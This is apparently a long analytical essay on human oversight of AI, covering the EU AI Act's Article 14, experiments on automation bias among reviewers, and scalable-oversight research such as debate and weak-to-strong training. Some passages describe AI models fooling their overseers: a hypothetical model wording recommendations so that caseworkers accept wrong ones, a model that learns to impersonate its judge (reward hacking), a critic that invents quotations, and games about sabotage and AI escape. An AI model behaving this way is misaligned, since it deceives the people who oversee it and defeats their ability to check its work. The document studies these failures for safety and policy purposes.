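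The deployer is responsible for that time. Under Article 26, the office must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it has reason to think that following the instructions may present a risk. Griesel and Matschak point out that the rules do not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An authority could argue that 2.4 minutes per claim is not "necessary support", but the office could reply that it is entitled to decide its own staffing. Parliament's wording, "necessary resources", would have given the authority a better argument.

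The caseworkers would also struggle to find a pattern of unfair refusals. Article 14 covers monitoring of the system's operation, so the provider might have to supply a tool that displays refusal rates by group. But the office could give that tool to a manager, or to someone who already signs 200 claims a day. The claimant still has no part in oversight. The Act requires the office to tell claimants that it uses the system, and Article 86 gives them a separate right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. That right still applies when a caseworker signs the decision, which partly fixes the GDPR's odd result.

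The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The user may not act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified it. Separate checks let fewer false matches through. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in five, two who judge independently will both accept only one in 25, compared with one in five if the second just follows the first.

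This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and these are likely to be among the main uses of the technology. In November 2023 the Council's presidency argued for keeping nearly all of the Act's exceptions for law enforcement so that authorities could continue their "vital work" with AI. Even where the rule applies, one of the Act's recitals (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) suggests that it could be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs, which is the kind of proof Koulu had worried about.

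The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to the article, although lawmakers have postponed the date from which it applies.

### Did risk replace autonomy?

The expert group's 2019 guidelines presented oversight mainly as a way to protect human autonomy. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find the same link between oversight and autonomy in the 2020 White Paper, but not in the Act, where the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. The April 2021 proposal therefore seems to have redefined the purpose of oversight.

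Lawmakers kept the older purpose of respecting dignity and autonomy in the Act's recitals, which can help a court interpret a duty but do not create one. Recital 1, in the text that the Council of the European Union (2024) published before final adoption, lists promoting "human centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes. Recital 27 refers to the expert group's seven principles and explains human agency and oversight in terms of respect for human dignity and personal autonomy. Risks to fundamental rights can also include risks to dignity.

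Article 14 itself requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's "level of autonomy". This means the machine's autonomy, not the human's, as it did in the expert group's 2018 draft, and so Article 14 partly repeats that draft's weakness. The benefits system has little autonomy, which suggests lighter oversight, but the same sentence also mentions risk and context of use, which support stronger oversight.

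The change of purpose matters most when the machine is right. If a system correctly refuses a claim and nobody hears the claimant, the refusal could still be unlawful under Article 22, because the complaint is about being judged by a machine alone. Under Article 14, it is harder to say what an overseer should have prevented, since the claimant was not entitled to the money. If caseworkers add more errors than they remove, Article 14's stated aim gives a reason to change the arrangement, which Article 22 does not. EU law now contains both purposes, and neither article provides a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

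The redefinition probably ended the argument among the negotiators. Their agenda for the final round in December 2023 had twelve topics, and human oversight appeared on it only as one of the exceptions for law enforcement. They may have argued about the purpose of oversight in technical meetings that the agenda does not record, but they did not need ministers or party leaders to settle the question.

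The AI Act did not end the argument among scholars about human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not define effective oversight, which gave scholars more to argue about. Corrêa and colleagues examined three things people hope oversight will add to fairness: less bias, someone who is accountable, and some empathy for the person's circumstances. They conclude that the Act supports these only in part, because of how it divides duties between provider and deployer and because it lacks rules on oversight at the level of the organisation. When the Act passed, nobody had shown that the abilities it lists for overseers produced effective oversight.

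### Laux's case for distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from this gap. Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts research suggesting that people are unreliable overseers, but proposes keeping human overseers in the law and designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail.

Laux borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who described a paradox of democracy. Citizens can trust a democratic government partly because its rules are written on the assumption that officials might be incompetent or dishonest, and provide ways to check and replace them. Laux applies this to AI because the Commission wanted the Act to create trust. People initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, the trust is misplaced and could harm them, so announcing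 an overseer could be worse than having none.

Laux distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it is made from those who can only correct it later, for example by auditing logs. Laux's later work with Baum develops this distinction. Either kind of overseer may lack competence or have bad incentives, which gives four areas of concern. The caseworkers belong to the first kind. They may not understand how the system treats late documents, and their workload gives them an incentive to agree with it. An auditor might have more time but depend on the audited office for future contracts.

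Six principles are meant to deal with these problems: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In the benefits office, they might mean that caseworkers give reasons for a refusal, auditors serve fixed terms, and more than one person decides difficult claims. The office might also keep the auditors separate from the managers who run the system, publish how often caseworkers override it, and ensure that claimants can challenge the result in court. These measures would give the claimant a role again, which Article 14 does not do.

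This seems a better answer to Bainbridge's problem than telling overseers to remain aware of their bias, because it doesn't depend on one person staying alert. But the proposal is based on democratic theory and hasn't been tested. The comparison works best for public bodies, as Laux acknowledges, though the principles may also be relevant to private companies. Checks also take time and money, and a second overseer may defer to the first just as the first deferred to the machine.

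Laux argues that the Act's vague wording "may well be as much as is currently possible", since the Act covers very different systems and lawmakers had no standards for effective oversight to refer to when drafting it. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out details, but it is less convincing for staffing. Lawmakers could have required deployers to give overseers enough time without knowing how many minutes each task needs.

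### A second idea of control

The Act also contains an idea of control from AI safety. During negotiations on the 2021 proposal, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The chapter places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

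Recital 110, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, gives examples of these risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists models copying themselves or training other models, and links risk partly to a model's autonomy and its access to tools. These concerns are close to the control problem that Bostrom and the corrigibility researchers discussed. The expert group had moved its own warning about self-improving AI out of the main text in 2019, and a similar warning appeared in the preamble to the AI Act in 2024.

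The recital does not refer to Article 14, and the duties for models with systemic risk do not mention human oversight. Article 14's own recital, Recital 73, comes closer to the safety researchers' meaning. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, and for a system that responds to its human operator. This is roughly what corrigibility requires, but it is only one clause in a passage mostly about giving overseers the right information and training.

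The separation could matter if the provider had built the benefits system on a general-purpose model. The company behind the model would have to look for signs that the model acts against human intent. The provider would have to make sure that caseworkers could notice anomalies and override the output, and the office would have to choose and train the caseworkers. If the model had learned to word its recommendations so that caseworkers would accept even the wrong ones, the caseworkers would see nothing unusual and have no reason to press the stop button. They would formally have all five abilities in Article 14, but using them would depend on evidence supplied by the model.

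## Tests of human reviewers, 2019 to 2026

Article 14 gives overseers the means to override an AI system, but this helps only if they can tell when the system is wrong. Researchers had begun testing this ability before the Commission proposed the AI Act, mostly with courtroom risk scores, and later tests used medical AI. The results depend a good deal on what human-AI teams are compared with, because a person using a system can do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone.

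### Risk scores

In many US courts, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied how people use such scores. They built a risk model from the records of 47,141 defendants and recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or be rearrested. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the model's score. The courts had released all these defendants, so Green and Chen knew what had happened, and they paid participants more for accurate estimates.

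Participants without the score wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none. Those with the score did so for 14.8%, and the model alone for 10.1%. The score improved people's predictions, but they still did worse than the model alone. More confident participants tended to be less accurate. Of the 156 people who described how they had used the score, the ten who simply followed it did best.

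The model did not use the defendants' race, but participants could see it. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced participants to raise their predictions 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants also predicted above the score 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants. This was partly because they gave extra weight to prior arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted.

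Later that year, Green and Chen tried to fix these problems by changing how people received the score, in a larger experiment reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They tested 1,156 people on the court task and 732 on predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. One group saw no score and a second saw only the score. A third got a form with the score already filled in, a fourth got an explanation with the score, and a fifth learned the true outcome after each case. A sixth made their own predictions first, then saw the score and could revise. The sixth group's predictions were the most accurate across the two tasks. But no group could judge how accurate the score was or rely on it less when it was doing badly, and the racial bias in the court task remained.

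The participants were members of the public, not judges, and they spent about a minute or less on each case. Experts might be better at spotting errors in their own field, which is one reason the medical experiments matter.

### Physicians and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 people a system that got worse as they used it. They describe all 48 as physicians, although 18 were medical students in their final year. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the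 last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50% in the last block, and anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite.

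Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help, but this group scored 52.08% in the last block, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.58%. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate over the experiment, so they scored lower because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement had also started to fall sooner than their trust in the AI.

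This seems to contradict Green and Chen, who got their best results by asking people to predict first. Their model may have been better than most participants, so revising towards it usually helped. Revising towards a failing system makes decisions worse. A designer who doesn't know how well the system will perform can't assume that asking reviewers to decide first will protect anyone.

The experiment was limited because the blocks always came in the same order and the researchers could not separate the effect of the AI's decline from that of the mismatched images. Participants also had no patient to examine. A real physician would have more information but would probably also be tired and short of time. A real fault might be much subtler than a drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

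Radiologists also did worse when AI suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the heart-sound study, by contrast, experience made no difference.

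Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had such training. Those who received error-free advice from a language model averaged 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, while those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have done with no advice.

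Reviewers may also have a reason to agree with a system they doubt. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI run a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has an incentive to go along with the AI, regardless of the hospital's policy on independent judgement.

### Counting errors

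A reviewer can correct most of a system's mistakes and still increase the total number. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those but wrongly overturns 90 of the 900 correct outputs, or 10%. There are now 130 errors, 40 that the reviewer missed and 90 that the reviewer introduced.

If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, review reduces errors only when

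*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Here the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.09. There are several ways to reverse the result.

| Situation | Errors without review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Reviewer spoils 5% of correct outputs instead of 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| System is wrong on 20% of outputs | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
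| System is wrong on 2% of outputs | 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 |
| Reviewer sees only 200 flagged outputs, which include 80 of the 100 errors | 100 | 48 | 12 | 64 |

With the original system, the reviewer breaks even by spoiling no more than about 6.7% of the correct outputs, or by catching 90 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer helps when the system is wrong more than one time in seven and does harm below that rate. A useful reviewer can therefore become a liability as the system improves, even if the reviewer's own performance stays the same. This is a numerical version of Bainbridge's argument about successful automation.

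The last row of the table is probably the most practical for the benefits office. If the system could flag doubtful claims this well, each caseworker would review 40 claims a day instead of 200 and have 12 minutes for each. The extra time might also raise the share of errors they catch, which the table holds fixed at 60%. But 20 errors would remain among the 800 claims that no one reviews.

Errors also differ in seriousness, so counting total errors isn't enough to judge whether review is worthwhile. If the reviewer's 60 corrections all reversed wrong refusals, and the 90 new errors were all payments to people who weren't entitled to them, review would be worthwhile as long as a wrong refusal was more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment.

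The first block of the heart-sound study resembles the original example because the AI was right 90% of the time. At their average accuracy, participants would make about 185 errors in 1,000 recordings, compared with 100 for the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, also found that, on average across many experiments, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

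Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight succeeds if the human and AI together either beat the AI alone or do no worse than the human alone. Taken literally, the first standard would make the last block a success, because 58% is better than zero, even though the participants would have done better without the AI. Green and Chen's participants would meet the second standard because they improved with the score, although the courts would have got more accurate predictions from the score alone.

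### Where review helped

The best example from actual use, now a few years old, comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions made when some scores were wrong. Green (2022) acknowledges in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an otherwise very critical review, that the staff overrode many of the errors. The result is hard to dismiss because the staff were practitioners doing their ordinary jobs.

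The strongest recent result comes from *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Telling them the system's overall accuracy, which is the usual practice, did not improve their decisions. They decided better when shown how it had done on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. They did not report understanding the system any better, so the benefit may not depend on explaining how the AI works.

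That fits the heart-sound study, where participants had seen the AI's overall validation figures and most still did not notice that it was failing. In the benefits office, a caseworker looking at a late payslip could see that managers had reversed 14 of the last 30 refusals for lateness. That figure would be a much better reason to open the hospital letter than a general warning about automation bias. But somebody must already have found out which earlier refusals were wrong, and a system that has just started to fail may have a misleadingly good record.

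Wang's result comes from comparing ways of informing reviewers, so it doesn't establish that the reviewers beat the AI alone. Much of the encouraging medical research has a similar gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. This is good evidence for giving clinicians AI, but it doesn't show whether an AI needs a clinician to check it.

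### A fault to fix or a reason to remove people

Many researchers treat these failures as a design problem. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes physicians' inability to filter out inaccurate advice as both a concern and an opportunity, because designers can change an interface more easily than they can regulate the advice doctors give one another. It recommends better ways to communicate uncertainty and tools that introduce physicians to a system's limits. Schlicker and colleagues also want better cues for the reviewer, as well as monitoring by hospitals and developers, who can see shifts across thousands of cases that no single physician could notice.

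In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a consultant's commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) proposes that an organisation slip known errors into its reviewers' work and measure how many they catch. The office could do this with a few dozen invented claims. It should also count how many correct results the reviewers overturn, because the error count above shows that a high catch rate alone proves very little.

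Others conclude that the human reviewer should be removed. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a stronger argument from a group that includes the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. The group expects AI to outperform both physicians and physicians using AI, and expects physicians to lose skills by relying on it. But in a survey cited in the same article, 99% of physicians said that they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, though physicians, like investors, have an interest in the answer.

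The experiments support removing reviewers only where the system stays reliable. In the first block of the heart-sound study, an unsupervised AI would have done better than the physicians, but by the last block it would have got every case wrong, with no physician to catch the errors.

### Green's case against the safeguard

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty, like Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that the evidence mostly shows they can't.

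The review includes evidence of officials overriding systems as well as trusting them too much. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode release recommendations based on risk scores, and detained more people as a result. Telling officials to trust the machine less might therefore help in one setting and make another worse. Guidance that treats a decision as automated when the reviewer agrees with the system too often carries the same risk. If a system is wrong on 10 outputs in 1,000 and reviewers overturn 100 to show that they are paying attention, at least 90 of those changes will be mistakes.

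Green's more serious criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

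Human oversight can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". This is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, and Green adds that the law helps to create it by naming the human operator as the safeguard.

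Better reviewers might therefore not satisfy Green. If an algorithm is unjust even when accurate, catching its errors makes its use harder to oppose. So someone who wants to improve the interface and someone who wants to ban police facial recognition can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what to do next.

The legitimation argument is harder to test than the claim about performance. Officials used human involvement as a defence in *Loomis* and the Detroit arrest, but neither these cases nor the survey of policies can show whether officials would have rejected the systems without that defence.

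### If accuracy is not the purpose

A defender of Article 22 could reply that none of these experiments tested the right's purpose. The original French case for it rested on humane decisions and responsibility, not on people being more accurate. If those are the aims, a reviewer who raises the number of errors from 100 to 130 may be acceptable, much as courts accept slower decisions so that people can have a hearing.

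Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and agrees that decisions requiring attention to someone's circumstances need human judgement. But he criticises policies for appealing to dignity and rights without evidence that oversight advances them.

The evidence on reviewers limits the argument from dignity without refuting it. A claimant gains little dignity from a caseworker who never opens the hospital letter. If caseworkers form their own view but then adopt the system's answer, as many of the physicians apparently did, it is also doubtful that the decision is theirs. The argument from responsibility is limited too, since it seems unfair to hold a caseworker responsible for missing errors that most trained people would miss. To test whether oversight serves these purposes, researchers would need to measure different things, such as whether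 claimants felt heard or whether a reviewer could give the real reason for a refusal.

### Proof before use

Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before using either. An agency would first consider whether to use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would weigh how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

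| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

The benefits office might need more than one arrangement. Checking whether income is below a limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for sending a payslip late takes a lot.

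If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency could first test members of the public in a laboratory, then its own staff, and would keep monitoring after the system was in use. Finally, it would publish its case and wait for public review and approval. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. In 2022 he found no policy that required tests of people and algorithms together before deployment, and Article 14 as adopted does not explicitly require them either.

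Green uses "human oversight" only for the judgement a person makes when an algorithm produces a particular result, and calls his alternative "institutional oversight". The EU's expert group would have counted much of that alternative as human oversight too, under "human-in-command". Its guidelines also gave people the power to reject a system altogether, so some of the apparent disagreement between Green and the guidelines is about who the overseer is.

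Agencies could object that the proposal asks too much. A small agency may have no one who can run an experiment, and a system may change before the council has voted on it. Cost alone is a weak objection to the early tests, though. Green and Chen paid their 554 participants an average of $3.54 each, which comes to just under $2,000, not counting the researchers' time. Green also limits the proposal to high-stakes uses.

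A better objection is that the proposal holds the new arrangement to a standard that the old one never had to meet. Suppose caseworkers alone would get 150 of 1,000 claims wrong, the algorithm alone 100, and the two together 130. The algorithm improves the caseworkers' decisions, but their review makes the algorithm's results worse, so the office could not show that the oversight works. If the claims needed too much discretion to leave to the algorithm, the office would apparently have to go back to 150 errors under Green's rule. Green rightly says that an agency that rejects an algorithm can look for other reforms instead of keeping things as they are, but claimants would have to wait for those reforms.

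## Tests of scalable oversight, 2018 to 2026

While Green and the medical researchers tested whether people catch the mistakes of systems like those already used in courts and hospitals, safety researchers tested whether people could supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. Few such systems existed in 2018, when safety researchers proposed amplification and debate, so they first had to find a way to simulate the problem.

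### A different shortage

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most ..." that a task requires. In 2016 the problem had been limited human attention, since the cleaning robot's user could recognise a clean office but could not inspect every practice run. Under the 2022 definition, an overseer might be unable to tell whether a single result is right, even after studying it for a week.

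More staff would solve the first problem but not the second. With 25 caseworkers instead of five, the benefits office could give each claim 12 minutes. The extra time would not help if the system applied the rules better than any caseworker and the caseworkers could not tell its rare mistakes from its correct but surprising answers.

Bowman and colleagues also specified that supervision consists of "labels, reward signals, or critiques". All three are judgements about a model's output that developers can use to train it, and the list does not include the power to switch a system off.

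Later papers often treat the two definitions as one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 paper among its sources for the problem of supervising systems "more intelligent than humans". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it for systems that may exceed "a human (or otherwise weak) evaluator", a wording in which the human is just one kind of weak evaluator. The cleaning robot in the 2016 paper did not exceed its human evaluators. Both later papers therefore cite the source of the older definition for the newer one, which is a sign that the newer meaning is stabilising.

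### Sandwiching

Bowman and colleagues took their experimental design, "sandwiching", from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model that has memorised both good research and debunked claims, and doctors would then check the advice.

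The non-experts have a capable model they cannot fully trust, as everybody might later. The experts make it possible to check who was right, which nobody could do in that later situation.

The 2022 experiment was a simplified version. It used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could chat freely with the model but not retrain it. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

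| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, unlike most of the human-AI teams in the research on reviewers. This may be because participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, asked it separately whether each possible answer was true or false, and restarted the conversation when they grew suspicious. A caseworker who sees one recommendation on a screen cannot question the model or check its answers in these ways.

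The experiment had only five participants per task, though, and the researchers dropped one from each group because the two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, so dropping them fit the design, but it selected for overseers who needed help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. On the exam questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, only 81% of the answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

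### Debate over a hidden story

The first trials of debate on this kind of reading task, in 2022, used human debaters and did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. Software marked their quotations as genuine if they matched the text. After three rounds, the judge, who never saw the story, chose an answer.

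Khan and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Share of correct answers | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate brought human judges close to the 89% that people with the text in front of them scored on comparable questions in an earlier study. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where nobody argued against the adviser.

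However, these judges lacked information, not ability. They were like a caseworker who has not read the file but hears genuine quotations from it from both sides. Their problem differs from that of a judge who can read the whole file and still cannot follow the reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was slightly better or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, judges found them equally convincing whether they were right or wrong.

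That last result matters outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when companies deploy a model, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy. The benefits office has the same structure, since the caseworker gets a recommendation and no second system argues for the claimant.

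OpenAI researchers moved to a more practical task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), training a model to criticise code written by another model. They described the work as the first demonstration that scalable oversight could help people assess a model's answers to real-world requests more thoroughly.

### A small model teaches a large one

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used models instead of people as judges, which made the work cheaper and faster. They called these models "stand-ins for human judges". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had already made a similar substitution at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and listed not having to work with people as an advantage.

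They wanted to know what happens when a strong model learns from a teacher who makes mistakes. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, errors included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure, "performance gap recovered" (PGR), is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

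where "ceiling" is the score of the copy that learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that merely matches its teacher gets 0.

A student can beat its teacher because it may already have learned much about the task, so the labels only need to indicate which task is meant. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants.

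The benefits office could train a model on its caseworkers' past decisions. If the caseworkers' mistakes were scattered, the model might learn the rule behind the decisions and apply it more consistently than they had. If they had always refused late payslips without opening the attached letters, the model could copy that consistent mistake. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors may differ from those of small models, and that future models may imitate people more easily.

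In 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al.) defined scalable oversight as "the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones", putting AI in the human supervisor's place. Engels, Baek and colleagues still hope that this process will let people oversee superhuman systems, through a chain in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

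To estimate real success rates, they had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. They rated the players' general ability on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. Across a gap of that size, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in judging a debate, 13.5% in a game of finding the hidden traitor, 10.0% in looking for sabotage in computer code and 9.4% in a role-play about stopping an AI from escaping. The rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger. These are extrapolations from games, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the task.

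### Results from 2026

Newer work partly explains why debate helps in some tests and not in others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second model criticise the solution and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

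In those three cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two combinations, judges checked much less after a critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence in itself. This looks a lot like automation bias in a machine overseer. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues admit. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, so a long debate may be unnecessary when the aim is just to check an answer.

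Debate was originally meant for training models, but this use remained mostly untested until recently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its answers contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

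The gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy did not fall as training continued, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop. But the critic worked as intended only under a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The critic also invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. It is unclear whether debate would work as well on questions with no definite answer.

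Carro and colleagues returned to human judges in October 2026, running five experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of a Claude model debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged one debate. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. When groups of judges voted, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

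Carro and colleagues see this as support for debate, and it is good evidence that debate can correct people who start out wrong. But debate isn't yet a usable form of supervision. Individual judges chose between only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and they still got more than four in ten wrong after hearing both sides. Their accuracy was far below the 88% that judges reached in 2024. One likely reason is that the earlier judges could rely on verified quotations, while these debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

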